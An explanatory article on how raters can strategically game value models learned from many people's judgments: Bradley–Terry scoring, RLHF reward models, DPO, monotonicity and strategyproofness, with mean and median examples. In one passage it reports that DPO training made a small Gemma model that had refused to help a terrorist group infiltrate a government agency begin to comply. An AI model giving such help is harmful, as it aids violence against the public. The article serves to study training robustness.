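# Strategic manipulation of value models learned from many raters

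## How many people's ratings become one value model, and how raters can game it

A value model is a function that scores each option, such as a video, a fact-checking note or a chatbot's possible answer, based on judgments from many people. Companies and research groups build value models because nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer helpful or a video worth recommending, but many people can say which of two they prefer. They then use the scores either to rank content for an audience or as the target in training an AI model.

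Raters are the people who supply the judgments, also called labellers, annotators, contributors or voters, depending on the field. A rater who knows that the scores depend on the ratings may misreport their opinions to move the scores toward the result they want. Voting theorists have studied this incentive since the 1970s. Learned models complicate the problem because a report about one pair of options can shift the scores of options the rater never looked at.

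### From judgments to scores

A platform can ask for a rating of a single option (is this note helpful?) or for a comparison of two (which of these answers is better?). Comparisons are often easier to give. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of students and job candidates, whom most people would rather compare than grade. An algorithm then searches for the scores that best predict the judgments. Where raters disagree, a rule has to combine their views into one score per option. The platform then sorts its content by that score or trains an AI model to produce high-scoring output.

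The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method of fitting language models to human preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers fine-tune the language model to maximize the predicted reward of its responses. The reward model is the value model here, and an annotator who shifts it also indirectly shifts what the language model writes to everyone else.

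Contributors to Tournesol, a collaborative platform for recommending online videos, judge which of two videos its recommender should show more often. Tournesol turns these comparisons into a global score for each video, which browser extensions display on the video's page.

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X. Contributors write short notes on posts that may mislead, others rate how helpful the notes are, and X shows a note publicly only if enough people from different points of view found it helpful. Researchers call this bridging, meaning that an item earns its score from the support of people who usually disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems.

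### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most systems that learn from comparisons use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, or some descendant of it. Each option $a$ has a score $\theta_a$, and the chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a}+e^{\theta_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\theta_b)}}$$

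Suppose 100 people compare $a$ with $b$, and 75 prefer $a$. The best-fitting difference between their scores is $\ln(75/25) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, because the formula then returns 0.75. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit equally as well as 0.55 and −0.55. Now suppose that 75 of 100 people also prefer $b$ to a third option $c$. Then $b$ leads $c$ by 1.10 and $a$ leads $c$ by 2.20, so the formula predicts that 90% of people would prefer $a$ to $c$, although nobody has compared them.

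That prediction may be wrong. People might split evenly between $a$ and $c$, or even favour $c$, and then no set of scores reproduces all three results. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from this problem, because developers fit the model by making the observed choices as likely as possible, whether or not people's preferences have the structure that the formula assumes. Fitting also fails if all 100 people prefer $a$, because a wider gap always fits better and the scores grow without limit. Fageot and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for scores far from zero, which guarantees a single finite answer.

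### One pooled model, or one model per person

A developer with comparisons from thousands of people can pool them into one data set and fit a single model, as if one rather inconsistent person had given every answer. RLHF usually works this way. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form in which training minimises a sum with one term per comparison, and the terms don't record who made each comparison. A rater who submits a thousand comparisons therefore contributes a thousand times as many terms as a rater who submits one, unless the developer sets a cap. The model also uses the same parameters to score every answer, so a judgment about two answers can change the scores of similar ones.

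Community Notes also pools its ratings into a single model, but that model includes each rater's leniency and viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from their history.

The alternative is to fit a separate model to each person and then combine the models, as the Tournesol platform does. *Tournesol* (2021) applied the Bradley–Terry formula to each contributor's own video comparisons, but a verdict of "equally good" had the same effect as no verdict. The platform has since switched to a generalised version that accounts for how strongly a contributor prefers one video. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for RLHF, which makes one estimate per labeller and takes the median of the estimates.

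Fitting a separate model to each person keeps other people's data out of that person's scores, so a designer can concentrate the defences on the step that combines them. However, each person has judged only a small fraction of the options, and on a private scale. Two people who agree entirely about a pair of films may score them differently, one giving −2 and 0 and the other 0 and 4. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that when people have scored different options, no reasonable method that rescales each person's scores independently can reliably recover even a unanimous opinion. The rescaling has to draw on other people's scores, which gives every rater a small influence over everyone else's scale.

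Some designs fall between a single shared model and separate models for each user. The system in *Strategyproof Learning* (2021) learns a global model and each user's personal model at the same time, and penalizes the distance between each personal model and the global one.

### Careless, malicious and strategic raters

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that developers elicit preferences rather than simply observe them, and that the labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. These problems call for different remedies.

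Careless raters are not trying to influence the model. Some misclick, which Fageot and colleagues describe as extremely common online. Others answer without having an opinion. Survey researchers have documented this since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people gave nearly random answers to the same question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this problem in two data sets of the kind used for RLHF. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of annotators would flip some close votes, but the inconsistency was also biased in a particular direction, so collecting more of the same data would not average it away. Removing the incentive to lie would not help either, because careless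 raters are not lying.

Malicious raters set out to do damage. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates a minority of raters who recognise helpful notes and deliberately rate them down. Computer scientists call such participants Byzantine, and usually defend against them by assuming an honest majority and bounding the influence of everyone else. Allouah and colleagues point out that this assumption fails on a large platform because some items will have no honest ratings, and a single malicious rater is the majority on those items.

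A strategic rater wants to move the scores closer to their own opinion. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of labellers who misreport their preferences so that a language model reinforces narratives they favour. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, treat this as normal in recommendation systems, where activists, companies and politicians all try to promote something and every user pulls towards their own target. Strategic raters will tell the truth if it serves them best, so a well-chosen rule can remove their motive to misreport, but a designer can only limit the harm from malicious raters. It can be impossible to tell from the data which kind of rater gave a hostile rating.

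A rule that is safe against any rater acting alone may still fail against two who plan their reports together. One person with many accounts (a Sybil attack) can coordinate them without having to recruit anyone or worry that someone will defect. Fake accounts are common; Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion of them in two years. Bridging makes such an attack harder, because a thousand accounts that all vote alike look like one faction. The attacker has to make them resemble people who disagree. Selvam and colleagues show that this is possible, though harder than piling up votes.

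### What strategyproof means

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can get an outcome they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $t_i$ for the true judgments of rater $i$, $s_i$ for anything else they might report, $r_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports, $M$ for the rule that turns reports into an outcome, and $u_i$ for how much rater $i$ likes that outcome, given their true judgments. The rule is strategyproof when

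$$u_i\big(M(t_i, r_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(M(s_i, r_{-i})\big) \quad \text{for every } i,\ t_i,\ s_i \text{ and } r_{-i}.$$

This standard is demanding because even one combination of other people's reports that would let a rater benefit from lying, however unusual, is enough to violate it. It also covers only one rater at a time, which on a platform means one account.

The definition stays empty until somebody says what raters want. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that a rater has a target $t$ and cares about the distance between the outcome and that target. For Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeller cares about how well the finished AI system does by the labeller's own lights, and not about the reward model as such. Both groups also define approximate versions. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow a lie to gain at most a fixed amount $\varepsilon$; El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a factor:

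$$\lVert M(t, r_{-i}) - t \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\lVert M(s, r_{-i}) - t \rVert$$

With $\alpha = 0.15$, an honest report leaves the outcome at most 15% further from the rater's target than the best possible lie would. The practical reason for tolerating a small gain is that it may not tempt anyone to lie, since a good lie takes information and effort to work out and risks exposure.

### Two opposing intuitions

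A value model should reflect its raters' judgments, and two properties make this precise. A model is monotone if judging an option more favourably never lowers that option's score. It is strictly responsive if every change in a rater's report changes the output, whatever the others reported. It is not obvious whether these properties make manipulation easier or harder.

Intuitively, a model that follows every rating should be easier to manipulate. A model that ignores its raters is strategyproof but useless. A plain average is close to the opposite extreme, because a single rater who can report any number can move the average to any value.

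Bradley–Terry scores, which Fageot and colleagues proved monotone, show the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose that 99 of the 100 people from before have already answered, 74 for $a$ and 25 for $b$. The last rater slightly prefers $a$ but thinks its lead should be only 0.5. An honest vote brings the lead to $\ln(75/25) \approx 1.10$. Because the lead moves with every vote, a false vote for $b$ brings it to $\ln(74/26) \approx 1.05$ instead, which is closer to the lead this rater wants.

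If the last rater cared only about which option comes out on top, though, a false vote for $b$ could never help. How much raters can manipulate the result depends on what they want and what they can report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when labellers can misstate only which option they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote. Labellers whose choices are partly random can also alter how often they pick each option, which is how they manipulate the result in the setting of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

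The other intuition is that faithful models are harder to game, because when a model can move the wrong way, an honest rating can hurt the option the rater prefers. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model scores options by multiplying their features by learned weights, and $a$ has one unit of some feature while $b$ has two. If a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, training lowers the feature's weight, which lowers both scores, $b$'s by twice as much as $a$'s. An option $c$ without the feature keeps its score and gains on both, so the rater's preference for $a$ has reduced $a$'s score and moved it down relative to $c$.

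They argue that a person who sees this may want to withdraw their honest data, or may start answering tactically instead of truthfully. Bareilles and colleagues likewise warn that such score changes could give annotators a reason to misreport. Both papers use this concern to motivate their mathematics. Their theorems describe how scores move, and neither group measured what raters do in response.

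This argument does not depend on such a measurement. If an honest vote for $a$ lowers $a$'s score and a vote for $b$ raises $a$'s score, a rater who wants $a$ to score well does better by lying, which violates the inequality that defines strategyproofness. Repairing the model removes this reason to lie, but the hundredth rater gained from a false vote even though the model's scores always moved in the right direction.

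## Monotonicity: whether a preferred option's score goes up

Raters on a platform keep adding comparisons and sometimes revise old ones. A definition of monotonicity must specify which changes clearly favour an option and require that the option's score does not fall when they occur. Fageot and colleagues define these changes using four operations on the data set.

They write each comparison as a triple $(a, b, r)$. The number $r$ is positive if the rater prefers $a$ to $b$ and negative if the rater prefers $b$, and its size gives the strength of the preference. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, 0.2 is a slight preference for $a$ and 1 is the strongest possible. Two of the operations only rearrange the data. One changes the order of the comparisons, and the other rewrites $(a, b, r)$ as $(b, a, -r)$, which means the same thing. The remaining two favour an option. A rater can strengthen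 an existing comparison in favour of $a$, say from 0.2 to 0.6, or somebody can add a new comparison in which $a$ beats another option by the largest amount on the scale. If any sequence of these operations turns the data set $D$ into $D'$, a monotone algorithm must satisfy

$$\theta_a(D') \ge \theta_a(D)$$

and this must hold for every option $a$ and every starting data set.

Monotonicity covers new comparisons only at the top of the scale, because a mild preference can reduce the preferred option's lead. Suppose the current scores predict that the next rater will put $a$ ahead of $b$ by 0.8, and that rater answers 0.3. The rater prefers $a$, but the answer is evidence that $a$'s lead is too large, so a sensible model narrows it. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a model that learns from comparisons and ratings together, a new comparison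 widens the lead exactly when its value exceeds the value that the current scores predict. Monotonicity therefore guarantees that a stronger vote for $a$ helps $a$ at least as much as a weaker one, but not that a mild vote helps $a$ more than no vote.

"Monotonicity" has another meaning in related work. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies functions whose overall mark never falls when one criterion, such as a hotel's cleanliness, gets a higher mark. That property concerns how one evaluator combines several marks for one item, not how a model learns from many raters.

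### Scores, leads and probabilities

Bareilles and colleagues distinguish several properties that people could mean by monotonicity. Suppose the data change to favour $a$ over $b$.

- Pairwise monotonicity requires that $a$'s lead over $b$ does not shrink.
- Individual-score monotonicity requires that $a$'s own score does not fall and $b$'s does not rise.
- Fully pairwise monotonicity requires that $a$'s lead does not shrink over any other option.
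- Individual-probability monotonicity applies to models that generate text. The chance of writing $a$ must not fall, and the chance of writing $b$ must not rise.

Pairwise monotonicity is the weakest version, since each of the others implies it. Fully pairwise monotonicity also implies the probability version when the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, which makes each option's probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. This is because $a$'s probability then depends only on its leads over the other options.

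Each property also has a global form, which covers any data set and any number of changes, and a local form, which covers only a tiny change to the data, starting from a model whose training has converged. Fageot and colleagues use a global definition that concerns individual scores.

### An honest preference that lowers the score

The earlier example, in which preferring $a$ to $b$ lowered both scores, is small enough to solve by hand. Fageot and colleagues give each option two features: $a$ is $(1,0)$, $b$ is $(2,0)$ and $c$ is $(0,1)$. Call the learned weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that training minimises squared error, plus a penalty that keeps the weights small (a "unit Gaussian prior"):

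$$\tfrac12\left(w_1^2 + w_2^2\right) + \tfrac12\left(\theta_a - \theta_b - r\right)^2$$

One rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with strength $r = 1$. Since $\theta_a - \theta_b = w_1 - 2w_1 = -w_1$, the expression becomes $\tfrac12 w_1^2 + \tfrac12 w_2^2 + \tfrac12(w_1 + 1)^2$, which is smallest at $w_1 = -0.5$ and $w_2 = 0$. If the rater reports the opposite preference, $r = -1$, the minimum moves to $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0$, and the scores change sign too.

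| Report | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ preferred to $b$ | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| $b$ preferred to $a$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The honest report puts $a$ 0.5 above $b$, so the model is pairwise monotone here. But the report also lowers $a$'s score by 0.5, which puts $a$ below $c$, an option nobody has compared with anything. The squared error doesn't cause this drop, because with the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula and the same penalty, $a$ also falls, to about −0.40, and $b$ falls to about −0.80.

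A rater who wants $a$ to score high therefore does better by claiming to prefer $b$, however many other people compare the two. With $n$ comparisons, $a$'s score is $-(r_1 + \dots + r_n)/(n+1)$, so a rater who switches from 1 to −1 raises it by $2/(n+1)$, whatever the others have said. With 100 raters, the gain is only about 0.02. But if all 100 prefer $a$ and say so, $a$ scores −0.99, lower than the −0.5 it gets from a single vote in its favor. A negative rating can also raise a note's score on Community Notes.

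Whether a rater benefits from lying depends on the rater's goal. If a platform recommends every option with a positive score, the false report gets $a$ recommended alongside $b$, whereas the honest report leaves $a$ out. A rater who only wants $a$ to stay ahead of $b$ has no reason to lie. If the three options are responses that a language model might write, with softmax probabilities, both reports reduce $a$'s chance from 33.3% to 30.7%, so a rater who wants the model to write $a$ would do best to skip the question.

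The model's behaviour can be defended. Suppose the first feature is rudeness, so that $a$ is a rude answer and $b$ is twice as rude. A preference for $a$ over $b$ suggests that people dislike rudeness, so it is fair to infer that the polite answer $c$ ranks above both. Preferring $a$ to $b$ does not imply that $a$ is good. But a rater who wants $a$ to do well is still worse off answering honestly.

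### Why the generalised Bradley–Terry model is monotone

The generalised Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by giving every option a score of its own, with no shared features. It chooses the scores that minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_a \theta_a^2 \;+\; \sum_{(a,b,r)} \Big[\Phi(\theta_a - \theta_b) - r\,(\theta_a - \theta_b)\Big]$$

The first sum pulls scores towards zero, with a strength the developer can adjust. The second sum has one term for each comparison. In each term, $-r(\theta_a - \theta_b)$ favours a score gap in the direction the rater reported, and $\Phi$ stops that gap from growing too large.

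The shape of $\Phi$ depends on what answers the platform accepts. The developer first specifies the distribution $f$ that answers would have if two options had equal scores, which the theory calls the root law. Then $\Phi(\theta) = \log \int e^{r\theta} f(r)\,dr$. If the only answers are −1 and 1, equally likely, this gives the Bradley–Terry model again, with scores half as large as before because the two answers are 2 apart. A normal distribution gives $\Phi(\theta) = \theta^2/2$, which is the squared error used above. The slope of $\Phi$ at a given lead is the model's predicted average answer, so each comparison pushes the lead up or down by the difference between the answer and the prediction, and an answer at the top of the scale always pushes it up.

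An analogy from Fageot and colleagues, who describe comparisons as heat pumps, helps explain why $a$'s own score must rise as well. Each score is a temperature, and a stronger preference for $a$ over $b$ pumps heat from $b$ into $a$. Existing comparisons act like metal rods that conduct heat between the options they connect, and the penalty lets heat leak away from every option. As $b$ cools, it may draw some heat from $a$ through the rods, but less than the pump adds to $a$.

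The proof restates this in terms of random walks. A walker moves from option to option along the comparisons and may stop at any step. A walker who starts at $b$ must reach $a$ before stopping there, so they are no more likely to stop at $a$ than a walker who starts at $a$. These two probabilities correspond to the cold that reaches $a$ and the heat that stays there, respectively. A 2023 proof allowed at most one comparison per pair of options, while this one allows repeats.

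Suppose one rater has judged $a$ and $d$ equal, and another then prefers $a$ to $b$ by 1. With squared error, the scores become 0.25 for $a$, 0.125 for $d$ and −0.375 for $b$. The equal judgment raises $d$ along with $a$, but only half as far. Bareilles and colleagues prove that in the generalised Bradley–Terry model, favouring $a$ over $b$ never shrinks $a$'s lead over any option, so the model also satisfies the fully pairwise and probability versions of monotonicity.

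The drawback is that the model gives a score of zero to every option that nobody has compared, because such an option appears only in the penalty, which is smallest when the score is zero. A new video from a channel whose other videos all score well would start with the same score as a new video from a channel that everyone dislikes.

### Scoring options that nobody has compared

Fageot and colleagues asked whether a model could generalise to new options and stay monotone. The simplest design that does both sorts options into categories that don't overlap, such as the channels on a video platform. Each video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own. (Machine-learning researchers call this a one-hot encoding, because each video has a 1 for its own channel and a 0 for every other.)

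Suppose $a$ and $d$ come from one channel and $b$ from another, and a single rater prefers $a$ to $b$ by 1. With squared error and equal penalties on channel scores and individual scores, $a$ gets 0.4 and $b$ gets −0.4. Half of $a$'s score comes from its channel's score, which $d$ shares, so $d$ gets 0.2 even though no one has compared it with anything.

Categories are a special case of what Fageot and colleagues call diffusion embeddings. An embedding is a list of features for each option, like $(1,0)$ above. The test for a diffusion embedding takes the matrix of inner products between every two options' feature lists, adds any positive amount to the diagonal, and inverts the result. The embedding passes if the inverse has no positive entries off the diagonal and each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Shared features then spread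 a comparison's effect to similar options, but Fageot and colleagues prove that every diffusion embedding gives a monotone model, whatever comparisons people submit.

With only two options, an exact test is simpler. Unless the two feature lists are identical, the model is monotone if and only if their inner product is no larger than the smaller of their squared lengths:

$$x_a \cdot x_b \;\le\; \min\left(\lVert x_a\rVert^2, \lVert x_b\rVert^2\right)$$

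The options $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ fail the condition because their inner product, 2, exceeds the smaller squared length, 1. Failures come from options that point in the same direction but differ in length.

Giving each option a private feature as well fixes this. If every private feature has size 2, each squared length rises by 4 while the inner product of $a$ and $b$ stays at 2, and the enlarged embedding is a diffusion embedding. Under the honest preference, $a$ now scores 0.3, $b$ scores −0.6 and $c$ scores 0, while the false report would lower $a$ to −0.3. The model also loses part of the inference about rudeness, since it now ranks a rude answer above a polite one until somebody compares them.

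Overlapping categories can break monotonicity even when each category alone would not. In one example from Fageot and colleagues, videos 1 and 2 share one feature, videos 2 and 3 share another, and there are no private scores. Suppose raters have compared all three pairs and judged every pair equal. If one rater then changes to preferring video 1 to video 2 by 1, squared error lowers video 1's score from 0 to −0.125, while video 2 falls to −0.5 and video 3 to −0.375. They also found a five-option case where monotonicity fails even though each option belongs to exactly one category in each of two systems, such as channel and topic. Strong enough private scores restore monotonicity for any given pattern of comparisons.

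Features picked without this condition in mind often fail it. Fageot and colleagues generated random features for up to 15 options and checked whether the resulting model would be monotone. The model was usually monotone when there were many features relative to options, but much less often when options far outnumbered features. Adding a private feature for each option made monotonicity considerably more likely.

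Two tests also measured accuracy, using simulated raters whose true scores were known. The first used 25 options and 500 comparisons, and compared a model with private scores only (ordinary generalised Bradley–Terry), one with shared features only, and one with both. The combined model had the lowest error, but the shared features were random, so it had no guarantee of monotonicity. The second test used 20 options in 10 categories, where the guarantee does hold, and the model that used the categories needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy. Both tests generated their data from the same kind of model that did best, so the gains are a best case. Real ratings may not fit such a model; for example, viewers may not judge a video by its channel at all.

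### What direct preference optimisation guarantees

Language models have far more complicated features, and developers do not choose them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut for training them on human preferences. It skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, so that the language model's own probabilities serve as the scores. For a preferred response $a$ and a rejected response $b$, training minimises

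$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage of training, and $\beta$ is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the lead $m$. If the log-probability of $a$ falls by 2 and that of $b$ falls by 5, the lead grows by $3\beta$ and the loss improves, exactly as it would if $a$ had risen by 3 and $b$ had stayed put.

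Bareilles and colleagues prove that DPO is locally pairwise monotone. Suppose training has settled at a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and somebody adds a preference for $a$ over $b$ with a tiny weight $\varepsilon$. Write $s_a$ and $s_b$ for the two scores, $g$ for the direction in parameter space that increases the lead $s_a - s_b$ fastest, and $H$ for the matrix that describes how the loss curves. After retraining, the changes are approximately

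$$\Delta(s_a - s_b) \approx \varepsilon k\, g^{\top} H^{-1} g, \qquad \Delta s_a \approx \varepsilon k\, (\nabla s_a)^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

with $k$ a positive number. The first expression has $g$ on both sides of $H^{-1}$, so it is positive whenever $g$ isn't zero. The second has two different vectors and can take either sign.

The theorem's guarantee is local as well as pairwise. It covers a small enough change near a settled minimum, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. A larger change could send a language model to a different minimum, and the guarantee would not cover the difference between the two. The guarantee becomes global if the loss is convex and the penalty on the weights is strong enough to leave a single minimum. A model with fixed features and learned weights can meet this condition, so the three-option example is globally pairwise monotone. A reward model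 would also qualify if the developer trained only its final linear layer with such a penalty, but a language model with all its parameters trained does not.

Bareilles and colleagues' proof of monotonicity for individual scores requires a much stronger condition. For each prompt, they consider a matrix with a row and a column for every possible response, and each diagonal entry must be at least as large as any other entry in its row. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with response length, and they consider it highly unlikely that any preference-trained language model meets the condition.

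A single training step raises $a$'s score if $\lVert\nabla s_a\rVert^2$ is larger than $\nabla s_a \cdot \nabla s_b$. In the three-option example, these gradients are the feature lists, so the first quantity is 1, the second is 2, and the score falls. The risk of a fall is therefore greatest when the model represents two responses as similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that also link falling probabilities to pairs of similar responses.

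### What happens to preferred responses in training

Bareilles and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models from Meta: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and 1 billion. They trained each version with DPO on UltraFeedback, a data set of preferences collected from AI feedback, and recorded how each training step changed the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Either score could rise or fall. The base models tended to behave better than the instruction-tuned ones, but not reliably. The researchers published the curves but did not count how often the scores moved the wrong way.

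In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured the effect over a whole training run. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 on average and that of rejected ones by 26.35. The lead grew by 14.45, as intended, but the preferred responses became nearly 150,000 times less likely. The table compares DPO with three of the alternatives they tested.

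| Method | Change in lead | Change in preferred responses | Change in unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO aims for a fixed lead instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO adds a target for the scores themselves. Mouiche and Bahi propose Gate-DPO, which weakens the push against a rejected response once it is already improbable. All three methods reduce the lead somewhat. Bareilles and colleagues point out that IPO also loses the pairwise guarantee, because a further vote for $a$ lowers the lead if it already exceeds IPO's target.

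To tell whether lying would help, a rater would need to compare the model trained with their honest vote to the model trained with the opposite vote. Mouiche and Bahi instead compare the model before and after training on everybody's votes, so a preferred response may have lost probability because of other people's preferences. Their averages also give no reason to lie, since a rater who reversed their vote would turn their favourite into a rejected response, and the probability of rejected responses fell much further. However, the theory suggests that lying can help when the vote is one among very many, because reversing the vote reverses the direction of its small effect. If the honest vote lowers $a$'s probability, the false vote raises it. Neither group tested this by retraining a model with a vote reversed.

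Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the two responses lose must go to other responses, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that these may be outside the training data. The result can be the opposite of what the raters wanted. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, where $c$, the option nobody had compared, was an unsafe answer, a small Gemma model that had refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency began to comply after DPO.

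This effect is called likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it, and *ACPO* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that handle images as well as text. The effect also occurs in models much larger than Llama 8B. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says that while NVIDIA was training a 340-billion-parameter model, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell as the gap between them grew. This happened even when the preferred responses were of high quality, so the model was not just moving away from two bad answers.

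NVIDIA addressed this by adding a second term to the loss that directly rewards the model for producing the preferred response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) uses a similar term and reports that it largely suppresses the fall in the preferred response's probability. It does not test whether the fall would occur in the same setting without the term. The theorem of Bareilles and colleagues does not cover a loss with such a term, because the loss depends on the preferred response's probability as well as its lead over the rejected response.

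Chen and colleagues build the requirement into the training step. For pairs of responses to which the original model assigns similar probabilities, they try many small random changes to the parameters and check whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. They then use the results to choose the direction in which to move the parameters. In repeated trials on one pair of responses each for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, neither probability moved the wrong way, but the changes were tiny. In one Llama trial, the preferred response's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728. The method also improved benchmark results for the newer Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, but Chen and colleagues report no such likelihood checks for those models.

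## Why exaggeration moves a mean and not a median

A rater can still gain by voting falsely under a monotone model, as the hundredth rater did. The reason is easier to see with one option and one score. Each rater reports a number from 0 to 10, a rule turns the reports into the option's score, and each rater wants that score to be as close as possible to their own target.

Suppose five raters have the targets 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. If they all report honestly, the mean and the median are both 5, and the rater at 6 would like the score to be a little higher. This is what that rater can achieve while the other four stay honest:

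| Report of the rater at 6 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 6 (honest) | 5.0 | 5 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 5 |

Reporting 10 moves the mean from 5 to 5.8, most of the way to the rater's target. The median stays at 5, because the rater's score was already above it and still is. The rater can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which lowers it. The raters at 2 and 3 want a lower score, but they can only raise the median.

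Both rules are monotone: going down the table, neither column ever falls. Only the mean is strictly responsive, meaning that every change in a report changes the score. (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, use "strict responsiveness" for a weaker property, that the score rises when every rater's report rises. The median has that one.)

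A large crowd shrinks each rater's effect on the mean but doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. Among 1,000 raters on this scale, one person can move the mean by at most 0.01. But if 200 raters hold each of the five targets and everyone whose target is 6 reports 10, the mean again rises to 5.8 and the median stays at 5. Raters also need little information to exaggerate, since in a large crowd each only has to guess whether the score will fall above or below their target.

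If all five raters exaggerate under the mean, their reports settle at 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, where nobody can gain by changing. The mean is still 5, but only by coincidence, and the reports no longer show that one rater wanted 6 and another 9. With four targets of 7 and one of 0, the mean is 5.6 if everyone reports honestly. The four can raise it to exactly 7 by reporting 8.75 each while the fifth reports 0. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, derive bounds on the gap between the average vote and the average opinion in a large population.

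Some raters do aim at a result in this way. Judges at wine competitions often award points for 14 attributes of a wine, and the sum decides the medal. *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) reports strong evidence that judges first decide which grade to give and then choose points that add up to it.

In this model, an honest rater reports their target, which is the score they want the option to receive, even if they think it deserves a different one. A rater who thinks a video deserves a 3 but is paid to promote it has a target of 10, and reporting 10 moves the median from 5 to 6. Using the median removes the reason to exaggerate a target, but it doesn't prevent payment from changing the target itself.

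### When exaggeration pays

Hold everyone else's reports fixed. Let $t$ be one rater's target and $f(r)$ the score that results if this rater reports $r$. The case against strictly responsive rules rests on four premises:

1. The rater prefers scores closer to $t$.
2. $f$ is continuous and strictly increasing.
3. The honest report leaves the score short of the target, so $f(t) < t$. (If the score is too high, the argument runs in reverse.)
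4. The scale leaves room above $t$.

The fourth premise allows the rater to report slightly more than $t$. The second implies that this raises the score, and that a small enough exaggeration does so without pushing the score past $t$, so the rater gains.

The argument doesn't apply to the median, which fails the second premise because it doesn't change when a rater exaggerates to pull it towards their target. The fourth premise fails for a rater whose target is 10, who has no room to exaggerate. The third fails for the rater whose target is 5, who already has the score they want, but only until somebody else changes their report. A strictly responsive score then moves away from 5, which gives that rater a reason to exaggerate too. So with two or more raters, no continuous and strictly responsive rule is strategyproof. That rules out weighted means that give every rater some weight, as well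 as averages that a developer shrinks towards zero.

### Why a strategyproof rule has to be monotone

A short proof shows that a designer cannot protect a single score from exploitation by giving up monotonicity, that is, by letting the score sometimes move in the opposite direction from the ratings.

Let $A$ be the set of scores that one rater can produce by changing their report while the others' reports stay fixed. In the example, the rater at 6 can produce any mean from 3.8 to 5.8, or any median from 3 to 5. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest report must produce the score in $A$ nearest to the rater's target, because otherwise the rater would submit a different report to get a nearer score. The median meets this condition, since 5 is the reachable score nearest to 6, but the mean does not, since an honest report produces 5 when 5.8 is reachable.

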